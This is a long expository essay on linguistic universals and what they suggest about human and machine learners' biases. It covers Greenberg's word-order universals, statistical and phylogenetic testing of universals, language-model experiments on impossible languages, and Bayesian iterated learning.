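# Linguistic Universals as Evidence about the Biases of Human and Machine Learners

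## What languages share and what it might say about learners

A linguistic universal is a pattern that linguists propose to hold in all human languages, or in far more of them than chance would predict. The grammars of the more than 7,000 known languages differ enormously, yet some word arrangements recur in unrelated languages while others are rare or missing. Many researchers attribute this imbalance to learning. Every generation of children must learn its language anew, and if children learn some grammars more easily than others, those grammars should become common over time. A survey of the world's grammars would then be indirect evidence about the human mind. Researchers have recently extended this reasoning to artificial neural networks that learn from text, because these networks allow experiments that nobody could run on a child.

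The simplest universals are absolute, of the form "all languages have X". In *Linguistic Universals*, Croft (2025) gives nouns and verbs as the usual example and says that such universals are few. Far more are implicational, of the form "if a language has X, it has (or tends to have) Y". For instance, if a language puts adjectives before the noun, it also puts demonstratives (words like "this" and "that") before the noun. English does both, as in "this red book". Spanish, as in *este libro rojo* ("this book red"), is also consistent with the rule, which doesn't apply to languages whose adjectives follow the noun. The rule excludes only one of the four combinations, in which the adjective comes before the noun and the demonstrative after it.

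Even that one exists in Efik, a language of Nigeria, as Greenberg (1963) noted in *Universals of Language*, the founding work of the modern field. He claimed only that the general pattern holds "with overwhelmingly more than chance frequency". Such a universal is statistical, so exceptions do not refute it as long as they stay much rarer than expected by chance.

### Three patterns

Most phrases have a head, the word that determines what kind of phrase it is, and dependents that complete or modify it. In "read the book" the head is the verb, and in "from Tokyo" it is the preposition. Word-order harmony is a language's tendency to put heads consistently before or consistently after their dependents. English is harmonic in these two phrases because the head comes first in both. Japanese is also harmonic in them, but it puts the head last, as in "the book read" and "Tokyo from". The Japanese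 word for "from" is a postposition, which works like a preposition but follows its noun. In Greenberg's sample of 30 languages, 19 put the verb before the object, and 16 of those have prepositions. The other three, including Songhai in West Africa, mix the two orders by using postpositions. All 11 languages that put the object first have postpositions.

Greenberg's Universal 20 concerns the order of demonstrative, numeral, adjective and noun. When the three modifiers all precede the noun, six orders are conceivable, but Greenberg allowed only one, that of "these five large houses". When they follow the noun, the more common order is the exact reverse, "houses large five these". A less common alternative, which Greenberg illustrated from Kikuyu in East Africa, keeps the English sequence after the noun, as in "houses these five large". On this account, no language has "large five these houses".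 Later researchers have also studied how often each order occurs. *On the order of demonstrative, numeral, adjective, and noun* (2018) argues that the meanings of the three modifiers explain the frequencies better than their syntactic categories do.

The last example is the claim that grammatical rules refer to phrases and never count words, which linguists call structure dependence. English speakers turn "The man is tall" into a question by moving the "is" of the main clause to the front, however many words come before it. "The man who is tall is in the room" therefore becomes "Is the man who is tall in the room?" A rule that moved the first "is" would also work for "The man is tall", but here it would produce the ungrammatical "Is the man who tall is in the room?" *Innateness and Language* (Dupre, 2026) takes this example from the linguist Noam Chomsky.

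Everaert, Huybregts and colleagues (2015), in *Structures, Not Strings*, make the same point with "anybody", which needs a "not". "The book I bought did not appeal to anybody" is grammatical. "The book I did not buy appealed to anybody" is ungrammatical, even though "not" still comes before "anybody", because "not" is inside the phrase about the book. A counting rule would ignore phrases. It might put "not" after the third word of every sentence, giving "The old man not sleeps" but "My sister lives not in Leeds". Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, state the universal slightly more cautiously, saying that no language has rules that require counting positions beyond the second.

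Greenberg found harmony and Universal 20 by tabulating grammars and recording the regularities. Chomsky arrived at structure dependence by considering how children learn, a problem that one language is in principle enough to pose. Adults know that the main-clause "is" moves. Chomsky supposed that children hear plenty of questions like "Is the man tall?" and perhaps none of the longer kind, so general pattern-finding ought to lead them to the simpler rule and to mistakes they never make. He concluded that children must bring something to the task themselves. Dupre separates this conclusion from the further claim that what they bring serves only language. Everaert and colleagues call these innate, language-dedicated structures Universal Grammar. The two methods also yield different kinds of claims. Latin speakers could scatter the words of one phrase across a sentence, which counts against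 a universal about observable speech, but a Chomskyan can reply that the phrase is intact in the speaker's mental grammar. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suggestive, But Inconclusive, Lines of Research into Nativism*, Dupre therefore calls the two kinds "Greenberg universals" and "Chomsky universals".

### What a learner brings

The evidence any child hears is compatible with more than one grammar. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another when both fit the data. Griffiths (2009), in *Connecting human and machine learning via probabilistic models of cognition*, expresses such a bias as a prior, a probability p(h) for each hypothesis h before the learner has seen any data. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of h after data d:

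p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / Σ p(d | h′) p(h′)

Here p(d | h) is the probability of the data if h is true, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses the learner considers.

Suppose a child has two hypotheses about how to form English questions, "move the main-clause auxiliary" with a prior of 0.9 and "move the first auxiliary" with a prior of 0.1. "Is the man tall?" is equally likely under both, so even after a thousand such sentences the probabilities are still 0.9 and 0.1, and the child's preference depends entirely on the initial bias. If the child instead grows up among people who move the first auxiliary, and each long question they ask is ten times likelier under that rule, one such question raises the rule's probability from 0.1 to about 0.53, and a second raises it to about 0.92. This bias is soft because enough evidence can overturn it. A hard bias gives a hypothesis a prior of zero,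 which no amount of evidence can raise.

A bias can be strong or weak whether or not it is specific to language. A language-specific bias operates only in learning language, whereas a domain-general one operates in many kinds of learning. Xu and colleagues describe how either kind could explain harmony. The language-specific explanation is the "head parameter" that Chomsky's school once proposed, an innate switch that sets heads before or after their complements. The domain-general explanation is that people seem to favour simple descriptions in other areas of thought too, and one rule for all phrases is shorter than a separate rule for each. An innate bias need not be language-specific. According to Dupre, the psychologist Michael Tomasello explains language acquisition by innate capacities for finding patterns and inferring what other people are thinking, none of which is specific to language.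 Griffiths adds that a bias may itself come from knowledge learned in other domains.

### Four premises

The case for reading a universal as evidence about learners needs four premises.

1. The pattern is real.
2. It is not an accident of shared descent or contact.
3. Transmission carries learners' biases into languages.
4. No other cause accounts for the pattern.

If all four premises hold, the best explanation of the pattern is that learners favour it. This argument is weaker than a proof, and each premise could be false independently of the others.

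One valid counterexample refutes an absolute universal. A statistical universal fails if the imbalance disappears in a larger or fairer sample, and Greenberg chose his 30 languages largely for convenience. Whether a universal holds also depends as much on definitions as on counts. In the opening chapter of Greenberg's volume, Charles Hockett pointed to Nootka, a language of Vancouver Island, where all stems that take endings take the same range of endings. Its stems therefore don't divide into nouns and verbs, though its whole words roughly do. Nootka refutes the claim that all languages distinguish nouns from verbs only if the distinction has to appear in stems. Hockett also saw that linguists could easily protect a universal by declining to call any system that violated it a language. The linguists Nicholas Evans and Stephen Levinson went furthest in challenging the premise that languages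 share universals, arguing in 2009 that no proposed universal truly holds for every language studied.

Hockett imagined that every language except English had died out. Any fact about English, however accidental, would then be true of all languages. Many languages survive, but they come in families, and related languages resemble one another because of their shared ancestry. Six of Greenberg's thirty languages (Serbian, Welsh, Norwegian, Modern Greek, Italian and Hindi) descend from one ancestor, so a feature common to all six may reflect a single event in prehistory. Neighbouring languages also borrow from each other, and words for "tea" sound alike across much of the world because they spread through trade. A critic could defeat the second premise by showing that the pattern arose independently only a few times and that the other cases were inherited or borrowed. Griffiths mentions the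 extreme possibility that universals are just remnants of a common origin.

The third premise is that the preferences of individual learners shape whole languages. Xu and colleagues give the usual account, in which children reanalyse what they hear, reanalysis tends towards grammars that are easier to learn, and those grammars spread over generations. Griffiths derives a version of this account mathematically for idealised learners. The premise would fail if children copied their elders so faithfully that their own preferences had no effect on the language, or if change came mostly from somewhere other than learning. At least one trait of learners clearly leaves no trace in their language. Infants in English-speaking homes can tell apart two consonants that contrast in Hindi but not in English, and Dupre notes that they lose this ability as they learn English.

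Even if every step from learners' biases to languages holds, a shared pattern could have another cause. In *Syntax*, Gibson (2025) explains harmony by the difficulty of connecting words that are far apart. In "lived in houses near rivers", the preposition is next to both its verb and its noun. If it were a postposition, as in "lived houses near rivers in", three words would separate it from the verb and two from the noun. Speakers and listeners who avoid such distances would push a language towards harmony even if children found both orders equally easy to learn. Such an explanation defeats the fourth premise if it predicts the pattern as well as a learning bias does. Perhaps more often, it only weakens the inference, because causes can combine. Croft lists learning, processing, the structure of concepts and language change as explanations, and allows that each may be right in some contexts.

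The four premises imply a bias but don't establish whether it is specific to language. Xu and colleagues reason that if a neural network with no language-specific bias also learns harmonic languages more easily, domain-general biases could be enough to produce the human preference.

### How a language model learns, and how to score it

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, that assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be words or pieces of words.) The numbers start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training goes through a body of text position by position. After "The cat sat on the", for example, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the word that actually follows, say "mat", and adjusts the numbers slightly so that "mat" would have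 received a higher probability. Nobody gives the model a grammar or labels the verbs. Some models learn by filling in words blanked out from the middle of a sentence instead of predicting the next word.

A child hears perhaps 2 to 7 million words a year, according to an estimate Dupre cites in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models*, while large commercial models train on tens of trillions of tokens. Researchers who want to compare models with children therefore often train small models from scratch on roughly 10 or 100 million tokens.

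They then score the model on text held back from training. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned it in context. With base-2 logarithms, a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. The perplexity of a text is 2 raised to the power of its average surprisal, and a lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better. If three words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4, their surprisals are 1, 3 and 2 bits, the average is 2 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been picked from four equally likely options. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) uses a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of 50,257.

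Perplexity measures how well a model has learned a language overall, and surprisal can test a single rule. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English agreement should give "are" a lower surprisal than "is". To compare two grammars, researchers usually make a counterfactual corpus, which is real text altered by a fixed rule to follow a different grammar. They might move every preposition after its noun phrase ("He sat the table on"), train one model on the original text and another on the altered text, and record perplexity at intervals. If perplexity falls sooner or further for one text, they call that language easier for the model. Text in random order is harder for any learner to predict, so higher perplexity alone is not evidence of bias. Xu and colleagues also note that the field has no agreed measure of learnability.

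### Languages nobody speaks

Counterfactual corpora differ in how far they depart from real languages. An implausible language breaks a statistical tendency, but nobody claims that people could not learn it. English with postpositions would be implausible, yet Songhai has the same mixture of word orders. An unattested language is conceivable but has never been found. If Greenberg was right, a language with the order "large five these houses" is an example. An impossible language is one that linguists believe humans cannot acquire in the normal way, and the standard example is a language with counting rules. People may be able to work out such a language as a puzzle without acquiring it as a language. In a 2003 brain-imaging study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, which Dupre describes, learning rules from a real foreign language engaged Broca's area, a region associated with grammar,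 while learning rules that ignored phrase structure engaged regions used for general problem-solving.

Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between possible and impossible languages. The neurolinguist Andrea Moro, quoted in *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024), defines an impossible language by rules that depend rigidly on a word's position in the sequence. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues set out to test Chomsky's claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally well. They found no agreed definition of an impossible language and instead offered a continuum, from random shuffles of English to rules that count words. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls that ranking arbitrary because no theory explains why one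 impossible language should be more impossible than another.

Absence from the record cannot settle whether a language is impossible, either. *Anything Goes?* (2025) distinguishes unattested from impossible languages but treats the impossible ones as unattested by definition, and a language can be missing for reasons unrelated to learning. Ziv and colleagues give the absurd example of an English in which speakers say every sentence four times. They reserve "impossible" for languages that violate innate biases specific to language. This definition excludes harmony, which may have a domain-general cause, but it also assumes much of what the four premises were supposed to establish. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, Kallini and Potts (2025) propose gradually refining the design of models to better separate possible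 from impossible languages, and then asking what those designs imply about human biases. To judge whether a model has improved, though, they would still need languages that are clearly possible or clearly impossible.

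## Which proposed universals survive statistical testing

Greenberg counted every language equally, so each of the six Indo-European languages in his sample of 30 had as much weight as Basque, which has no known relatives. In 1992, the linguist Matthew Dryer retested Greenberg's correlations on 625 languages. He sorted them into genera, groups whose members are about as closely related as the Germanic or Romance languages, and counted genera instead of languages. He also split the world into six large areas and looked for correlations that held in all of them. If the areas were independent and both outcomes equally likely, the chance of all six matching a prediction would be 1 in 64.

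In the larger sample, harmony held between particular pairs of phrases, not between all heads and all dependents. Verb-object languages tend to have prepositions and to put possessors and relative clauses after the noun, as in "the roof of the house" and "the house that burned". Dryer found no correlation between verb-object order and putting adjectives after the noun, although linguists had repeatedly claimed one. *Phylogenetic typology* (Jäger and Wahle, 2021) found no credible evidence for it either, using different methods and more than twice as many languages. English, which puts verbs before objects ("read books") and adjectives before nouns ("red books"), is therefore not an anomaly.

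### Universals without exceptions

Greenberg and Dryer mostly studied tendencies. In *The myth of language universals*, Evans and Levinson (2009) challenged the stronger claim that some properties belong to every language, and concluded that "vanishingly few" do. They gave counterexamples to all eight features that the psychologists Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom had listed in 1990 as uncontroversial universals. For instance, Chinese doesn't mark tense on its verbs, and Kayardild, an Australian language, has no auxiliary verbs.

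Some of their other cases concern older proposed universals. Linguists had held that every language allows syllables with a consonant followed by a vowel, like "law", and that only some also allow syllables like "awl". In 1999 Gavan Breen and Rob Pensalfini described Arrernte, another Australian language, as having only syllables that begin with a vowel. Children learn Arrernte without difficulty, so a preference for syllables like "law" can be at most a starting assumption that they revise. Greenberg had also supposed that all languages form negatives by adding something to the sentence, but classical Tamil forms them by removing the tense marker. Another proposed universal is that languages with a special form for exactly two things also have a plural. But in Nen, a language of New Guinea, the basic verb stem refers to two, while a single suffix covers both one and three or more.

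Several linguists contested such examples in replies printed with the article. Andrew Nevins pointed out that a quarter of Arrernte words start with a consonant when said in isolation, which had forced Breen and Pensalfini to assume a silent vowel before it. Nevins could explain Arrernte's stress and plural patterns without that vowel by counting initial consonants toward syllable weight. Daniel Harbour doubted the Nen case because a distinction missing from one set of words may still exist elsewhere in the language. In Kiowa, a language of the southern United States, the word for "hair" distinguishes only two from any other number, but Kiowa as a whole makes finer distinctions.

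David Pesetsky objected to taking differences between languages at face value. In Tlingit, a language of Alaska, question words seem to appear in various places in the sentence. Seth Cable found that whatever precedes them is always the topic of the conversation, so they have a fixed position, much as in English. He was looking for that position because other languages have one. But Bickel complains in *Beyond universals* that linguists can rescue almost any universal by explaining away its counterexamples one at a time. Nevins's reply does more than explain away a counterexample, since it also accounts for facts about Arrernte stress, and other linguists can check it against more words.

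Pinker and Ray Jackendoff complained instead that Evans and Levinson had compared existing languages only with one another. No known language limits its utterances to two meaningful units, or marks predator and prey instead of subject and object. Human languages may look rather alike when compared with all conceivable languages. Some of these absences may have little to do with learning, though, since speakers limited to two units per utterance would soon need a more expressive language.

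The fiercest dispute is over whether Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, has syntactic recursion. Recursion means placing a phrase inside another of the same type, in principle without limit, as in "the friend of the brother of the mayor". Marc Hauser, Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch proposed in 2002 that recursion is the only component of language unique to humans. In 2005 Daniel Everett reported that Pirahã has none. According to Everett, its speakers have no subordinate clauses and can't even stack possessors, as in "Ko'oi's son's daughter".

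Fitch, Hauser and Chomsky replied that the claim about Pirahã would be irrelevant even if true. Some languages have only three vowels, and nobody concludes that their speakers are unable to master five or ten. They see the human language faculty as a toolkit, and a language need not use every tool. Evans and Levinson answered that this argument would put every feature of every language in the toolkit, although people can learn to ride bicycles without an innate faculty for cycling. They also thought it odd that the one defining feature of human language should be optional. Nevins and colleagues also disputed the claim itself in a 2009 analysis which, in Bickel's summary, found that Pirahã has nested phrases but limits them to one level in certain circumstances. Bickel prefers to treat nesting as a feature that languages can have or lack. A limit of one level is at least possible, because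 Kayardild has one. Nouns in its subordinate clauses take a case ending that no further case ending can follow, so speakers cannot embed a second clause inside the first.

According to the toolkit reply, people can have the capacity for recursion even if their language never uses it. If so, a language without recursion would not be evidence against that capacity, and surveys of languages could not test the claim. The evidence would have to come from what people are able to learn.

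### How many languages would be enough

Even if a survey finds no exceptions to a proposed universal, some may exist outside its sample. If a proportion p of all languages are exceptions, a sample of n independent languages will miss them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When one language in a hundred is an exception, a sample of 30 will miss them all about 74% of the time. Getting this risk below 5% would take about 300 languages, or about 3,000 if only one language in a thousand is an exception.

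In 2014, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson used real frequencies to calculate how often a sample of languages would suggest a false universal. They took 138 features from the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, a standard database, and repeatedly drew random samples of languages, checking each time whether an existing feature value was missing. A linguist who saw only that sample might have declared the missing value impossible, so the rate of such misses is the rate of false universals.

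Bickel reproduces Piantadosi and Gibson's results. They needed between 250 and nearly 1,500 languages to reduce the error rate to 5%, depending on how they corrected the database for relatedness. To reduce it to 1%, they needed 500 languages under the most favourable correction and more than 2,000 under some others. They suggested a rule of thumb of at least 500 independent languages, but the database contained only 212 families, and even separate families are not fully independent of each other. On these figures, counting languages will rarely establish that a pattern is impossible.

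Culbertson, Schouwstra and Kirby (2020) observe that any one of the unattested noun-phrase orders in Greenberg's Universal 20 could be absent by chance, because careful analyses exist for only about 700 languages. If one language in a thousand used the order "large five these houses", a sample of 700 independent languages would contain no example of it about half the time.

Evans and Levinson cite an estimate that people have spoken at least half a million languages, of which less than 2% survive, and fewer than 10% of those have a good grammar and dictionary. They credit Dryer's (1998) *Why Statistical Universals are Better than Absolute Universals* with the lesson that linguists should look for strong tendencies, because they will never find every rare exception. But a tendency is not useful if it comes from counting the same event many times.

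### Counting the same event twice

In an invented family, the Lake languages, the ancestor Proto-Lake put objects before verbs and used postpositions. It split into a northern and a southern dialect, and the southern one switched to verb-object order and then replaced its postpositions with prepositions. Each dialect later split into three languages, and neither feature changed again. A linguist who surveys the six living languages finds a perfect match between verb order and adpositions (prepositions and postpositions). If the languages were independent, randomly assigning prepositions to three of them and postpositions to the other three would produce this match only once in 20 times. But the match comes from a single pair of changes in the southern dialect, and that pairing could easily have been a coincidence.

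Suppose instead that Proto-Lake split directly into six languages and that three of them, on separate shores, each underwent both changes. The survey would give the same result, but the match would now rest on three separate episodes and would be much better evidence that one change encourages the other. A linguist needs a family tree, not just a list of living languages, to distinguish these histories.

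Contact between branches causes a similar error. If speakers of a northern Lake language grow up bilingual in a southern one, they may carry over its verb order and prepositions together. The copied pair then looks like a new episode of change on the tree.

The simplest remedy is to sample one language from each family. That discards most of the data, including the changes within families, which are the most direct evidence of how features influence each other. Since about 2000, some linguists have therefore borrowed methods that evolutionary biologists use to test whether two traits evolve together.

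### Testing a universal on a family tree

A phylogenetic test starts with a tree whose branch lengths represent time. Jäger and Wahle built theirs from word lists for 40 basic concepts. A program grouped similar words for the same concept, since these are likely to share an origin. It then used the groups and the sounds in the words to infer how the languages of each family had split. Because any such tree is uncertain, Jäger and Wahle sampled 1,000 plausible trees for each family and averaged their results over them.

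Two features with two values each put every language in one of four states. For verb order and adpositions, the states are object-verb with postpositions, object-verb with prepositions, verb-object with postpositions, and verb-object with prepositions. A language may change state along a branch, and a transition rate measures how readily it makes each change. Suppose verb-object languages switch from postpositions to prepositions at a rate of 0.4 per thousand years. The probability that such a language switches within a thousand years is then 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. If the reverse change has a rate of 0.1, a language that keeps its verb order will in the long run have prepositions 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80% of the time. The calculation assumes that a language's next change depends only on its present state.

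The branch lengths account for relatedness. Suppose two verb-object languages separated 200 years ago, and their ancestor had prepositions with the same long-run probability of 80%. Under the rates above, the probability that both have prepositions is 0.77, barely below the 0.80 for one language alone, so the second language adds almost no information. After 5,000 years of separation, the probability falls to 0.64, which is 0.8 × 0.8, the same as for two unrelated languages. Nobody recorded the ancestors, so the program sums the probabilities over every state each ancestor could have been in.

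Researchers then compare two models of change. In the independent model, languages switch from postpositions to prepositions at the same rate whatever their verb order, and change verb order at the same rate whatever their adpositions. This model has four rates because each of the two features can change in two directions. In the dependent model, each rate can vary with the other feature, so there are eight. For example, verb-object languages might acquire prepositions at a rate of 0.4 and object-verb languages at only 0.05.

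With eight rates to adjust, the dependent model can always fit the data at least as well as the independent one, so comparing the best fits would be unfair. Instead, researchers average the probability of the observed languages over all the rates a model allows, weighted by how plausible those rates were beforehand. The Bayes factor is the dependent model's average divided by the independent model's. Needless flexibility lowers a model's average, because many of the extra rate combinations predict the data badly. The more often the two features change together on separate branches, the more the Bayes factor favours the dependent model.

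### One history or many

In 2011 Michael Dunn, Stephen Levinson and colleagues ran tests of this kind on the Austronesian, Bantu, Indo-European and Uto-Aztecan families. They tested which of the 28 pairs formed by eight word-order features were correlated within each family. The families showed almost no agreement. Dunn and colleagues concluded that word order follows rules specific to each lineage. If so, the correlations that Greenberg and Dryer found across the world are not evidence of a bias that all learners share.

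Jäger and Wahle objected that Dunn and colleagues had only compared lists of correlations from different families and had never tested a universal model directly. A correlation can be missing from a list because the family has no variation to measure. Dunn and colleagues found that the order of noun and adjective was correlated with the order of noun and relative clause in Austronesian and Indo-European, but not in Bantu or Uto-Aztecan. In Jäger and Wahle's data, no Bantu or Uto-Aztecan language puts the relative clause first. A correlation can't be detected without variation in that order, so these two families don't contradict the others. Few families contain enough changes of every kind to give reliable estimates on their own.

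They therefore analysed the same eight features in 1,626 languages at once. The languages belonged to 175 lineages, 81 of which had only one member in the sample. For each pair of features, they compared a universal model, in which all lineages share one set of transition rates, with a model in which each lineage has its own. The Bayes factor favoured the universal model for all 28 pairs. It exceeded 100 to 1, a conventional threshold for decisive evidence, for every pair except verb-object order and noun-numeral order. A second comparison, based on how well each model predicts lineages left out of the analysis, also favoured the universal model for every pair.

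This result undermines the inference that there is no common pattern because four families disagree, but it does not show that all families change in the same way. The rival model was extreme, with separate rates even for a language that had no relatives in the sample. Families could share a general tendency but differ in its strength, and Jäger and Wahle suggest models between the two extremes as a next step. Their trees also leave out contact between languages, so some of the changes they treat as separate may have been borrowed.

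Within the universal model, 13 of the 28 pairs were credibly correlated, all in the harmonic direction. The strongest correlation was between verb order and adposition order, at 0.64 on a scale where 0 is no correlation and 1 is a perfect one. Verb order was also correlated with the position of the subject, the possessor and the relative clause, the same features that Dryer had identified. Adjectives, numerals and demonstratives formed a separate cluster, with positions that were correlated with one another but not credibly with the position of the verb.

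The same method corrects the raw frequencies. In the sample, 54% of languages combine verb-object order with prepositions and 42% combine object-verb order with postpositions. If languages kept changing at the estimated rates for long enough, these shares would be about 23% and 61%. Verb-object languages are common today partly because several large families happen to have that order. The two mixed combinations would rise from 4% to 15%, so harmony would remain a strong tendency but with many more exceptions than it has today.

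### A test of 191 universals

Two of Dunn's co-authors, Simon Greenhill and Russell Gray, later joined a much broader study that reached a different conclusion. In *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025) began with the Universals Archive, an online collection of more than 2,000 proposed universals. They used data from Grambank, which covers 195 grammatical features in 2,430 languages. Skirgård et al. (2023) had introduced Grambank partly because earlier resources had large gaps. They report that 84% of the data in the *World Atlas of Language Structures* are missing.

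Verkerk and colleagues kept only implicational universals that they could check against Grambank, which ruled out any about sounds or meanings. That left 146, and they split the complicated ones to get 191 simple statements of the form "if X, then Y". Because of gaps in the data, each test covered between 329 and 2,226 languages, with a median of 1,679.

The first analysis was a regression that estimated how strongly having Y is associated with having X. It also included each language's place in a family tree of the world's languages, its geographic distance from other languages, and the large region it belongs to. The analysis was repeated on 100 plausible versions of the tree. A universal had support if the 95% credible interval for the effect, the range that contains it with 95% probability, excluded zero. The regression supported 174 of the 191 universals (91%) when it left out ancestry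 and geography, but only 89 (47%) when it included them. Parts of the world tree are speculative, but 67 of those 89 universals still had support when plain family labels replaced it.

The second analysis compared dependent and independent models of change for the 89 universals, again on 100 trees. To pass, a universal needed a natural log Bayes factor above 10 even at the lower end of the 95% interval, which means odds of at least 22,000 to 1 for the dependent model. Sixty universals passed, or 31% of the original 191, and the pass rate depended heavily on the type of universal.

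| Type of universal | Example | Tested | Passed both analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | If nouns have case endings, so do some pronouns | 30 | 24 (80%) |
| Narrow word order | If the order is subject-object-verb, there are postpositions | 65 | 24 (37%) |
| Broad word order | If adjectives have the form of relative clauses, the order is subject-verb-object | 72 | 8 (11%) |
| Other | If possessed nouns agree with their possessors, verbs agree with subjects | 24 | 4 (17%) |

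Hierarchical universals rank related features and predict that a language with the rarer one also has the more common one. English fits the example in the table because it distinguishes "he" from "him" but uses "dog" as both subject and object. Another well-supported universal is that languages whose verbs mark the object also mark the subject. These universals relate features of the same kind, usually within one set of endings or pronouns.

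Narrow word-order universals, such as the harmony between verbs and adpositions, link one word order to another. Broad ones link word order to some other part of grammar, and most of them failed, including the example in the table. Those that survived often concern how a language shows who did what to whom, which it can do by word order or case endings. Sweeping statements did badly in all four groups. One that failed was Greenberg's proposal that languages with only suffixes have postpositions and languages with only prefixes have prepositions.

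Verkerk and colleagues found that universals proposed from small or geographically unbalanced samples, such as Greenberg's, were no more likely to fail than others. Many of the best-supported universals date from the 1960s and 1970s. Biased samples can therefore be useful for finding universals, even though they are poor for testing them.

The 60 supported universals overlap. Many of them involve the order of adposition and noun, often as one of two conditions. For example, one states that languages with prepositions and with numerals after the noun also put adjectives after the noun. Jäger and Wahle found no credible link between prepositions and the position of adjectives, but a clear one between numerals and adjectives, so this universal's support may come mostly from the numeral condition. A universal can also be supported even if many languages break it, because both analyses test whether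 two features go together.

For each surviving universal, Verkerk and colleagues also used the dependent models to compare the rates at which languages arrive at the combination "X and Y" with the rates at which they leave it for a state with only one of the two. Arrivals tended to be faster for the narrow word-order and hierarchical universals, a moderate but statistically significant difference. The difference was not significant for the broad word-order and other universals, perhaps because so few of them were left to test. One would expect some such difference in pairs of features that had already passed a test for correlated change, so this result does not independently confirm the universals.

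Statistical testing can support the premise that a pattern is not an accident of descent. Verkerk and colleagues reconstructed the probable history of two strongly supported universals, the pairing of subject-object-verb order with postpositions and the pairing of case on nouns with case on pronouns. Both pairings are concentrated in certain lineages, but they have also arisen repeatedly in different families and regions, which a single inheritance could not produce. The analysis cannot identify the cause, which might lie in learning, communication or the usual paths of language change.

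### False, weak or untestable

Of the 191 universals, 131 failed at some stage, but failing a test does not necessarily refute a universal. The 17 that had no support even before the correction for ancestry and geography are the most likely to be false, since uncorrected counts tend to exaggerate connections. For the rest, a narrow interval around zero for the estimated effect means that any connection is weak, while a wide interval that includes zero is compatible with either no connection or a strong one.

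Jäger and Wahle estimated the correlation between verb order and the position of demonstratives at −0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.12. That interval is narrow enough to rule out anything like the 0.64 for verb order and adpositions. But the Bayes factor wasn't large enough for them to conclude that the correlation is exactly zero for this or any other of the 28 pairs.

Wide intervals are likely where a feature is rare or has seldom changed. If all the evidence for a universal came from the first history of the Lake languages, the correction for ancestry would reduce that evidence to one episode, and the universal would fail the test whether or not it was true. Verkerk and colleagues describe many proposed universals as artefacts of shared descent and contact, which is probably right for many of those that the correction eliminated. But any one of them could instead have lost support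 because too few separate changes remain to decide whether it is true.

The results also depend on the threshold, and some of the 29 universals that dropped out between the first and second analyses may have come close to meeting it. A universal whose interval for the log Bayes factor started at 8 would have odds of about 3,000 to 1 in its favor and still count as unsupported, although Jäger and Wahle treat 100 to 1 as decisive. Other universals may have failed because their original wording was too vague to turn into yes-or-no questions about a grammar, and a more exact version might pass.

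These tests cannot assess universals without exceptions, because they look for correlations between changes in features. If the rules of every language refer to phrases and never count words, there is no change to correlate. Perhaps children cannot learn counting rules, or perhaps the ancestral languages happened to lack them and no later language developed them. A family tree would look the same in either case, so the argument for structure dependence has to rest on evidence about learners.

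## How learners' biases spread through generations of a language

Learners' biases can explain a universal only if they affect the languages that learners speak. Researchers study this effect with models of iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the output of an earlier learner. In the version that the linguist Simon Kirby introduced in 2001, the first learner hears some utterances and settles on a language that might have produced them. A second learner then learns from the first learner's own utterances, and the process repeats for as many generations as the modeller chooses.

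In early simulations of this kind, orderly languages emerged with many types of learning program, including neural networks, but it was hard to tell how much of the order came from biases the programmers had unknowingly built into the learners. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) removed this uncertainty by making every learner follow Bayes' rule, so that the prior contains all of the bias. They interpret the prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before adopting a language, whether or not the reason for needing that much is specific to language.

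### Why samplers end at the prior

A learner who has heard the utterances d can work out the probability p(h | d) of every language h, but must then choose one to speak. A sampler chooses at random in proportion to these probabilities. If language A has a probability of 0.7 given d, a sampler adopts it seven times out of ten.

The probability that someone who learns from a speaker of language j ends up speaking language i is then

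q(i | j) = Σ p(i | d) p(d | j)

where the sum runs over everything the learner might hear. This probability depends on the teacher's language but not on the language of the teacher's own teacher, which makes the sequence of languages a Markov chain. If we know how likely each language is in one generation, these transition probabilities give us its probability in the next. A distribution that stays the same from one generation to the next is stationary. A chain has only one stationary distribution, and approaches it from every starting point, as long as learners can get from any language to any other in some number of generations and the languages don't alternate in a fixed cycle.

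For samplers, the stationary distribution is the prior. To prove it, suppose that in some generation the probability of each language j equals its prior, p(j). The next learner then hears d with probability Σ p(d | j) p(j), summed over the languages. This is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so call it p(d). The probability that the learner adopts language i is

Σ p(i | d) p(d) = Σ [p(d | i) p(i) / p(d)] p(d) = p(i) Σ p(d | i) = p(i)

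where the sums run over all possible data. The two p(d) terms cancel, and the last sum equals 1 because a speaker of i is certain to produce some data or other. The next generation therefore has the same distribution as the one before.

The influence of the first speaker's language fades over generations, whereas the prior affects every new learner. The proof does not depend on how much each learner hears. Griffiths and Kalish illustrated this with 260 simulated languages, four of which were compositional, meaning that parts of an utterance stood for parts of its meaning. The compositional languages appeared about as often as the prior predicted, whether each learner heard one, three or ten utterances.

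A chain with one person in each generation doesn't look much like a speech community, but the same mathematics applies to a very large population in which everyone learns from one randomly chosen member. The share of people in that population who speak each language converges to that language's prior probability. If human learners learned this way, linguists could infer the prior directly from a survey of the world's languages, provided enough time had passed.

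### Samplers and maximisers

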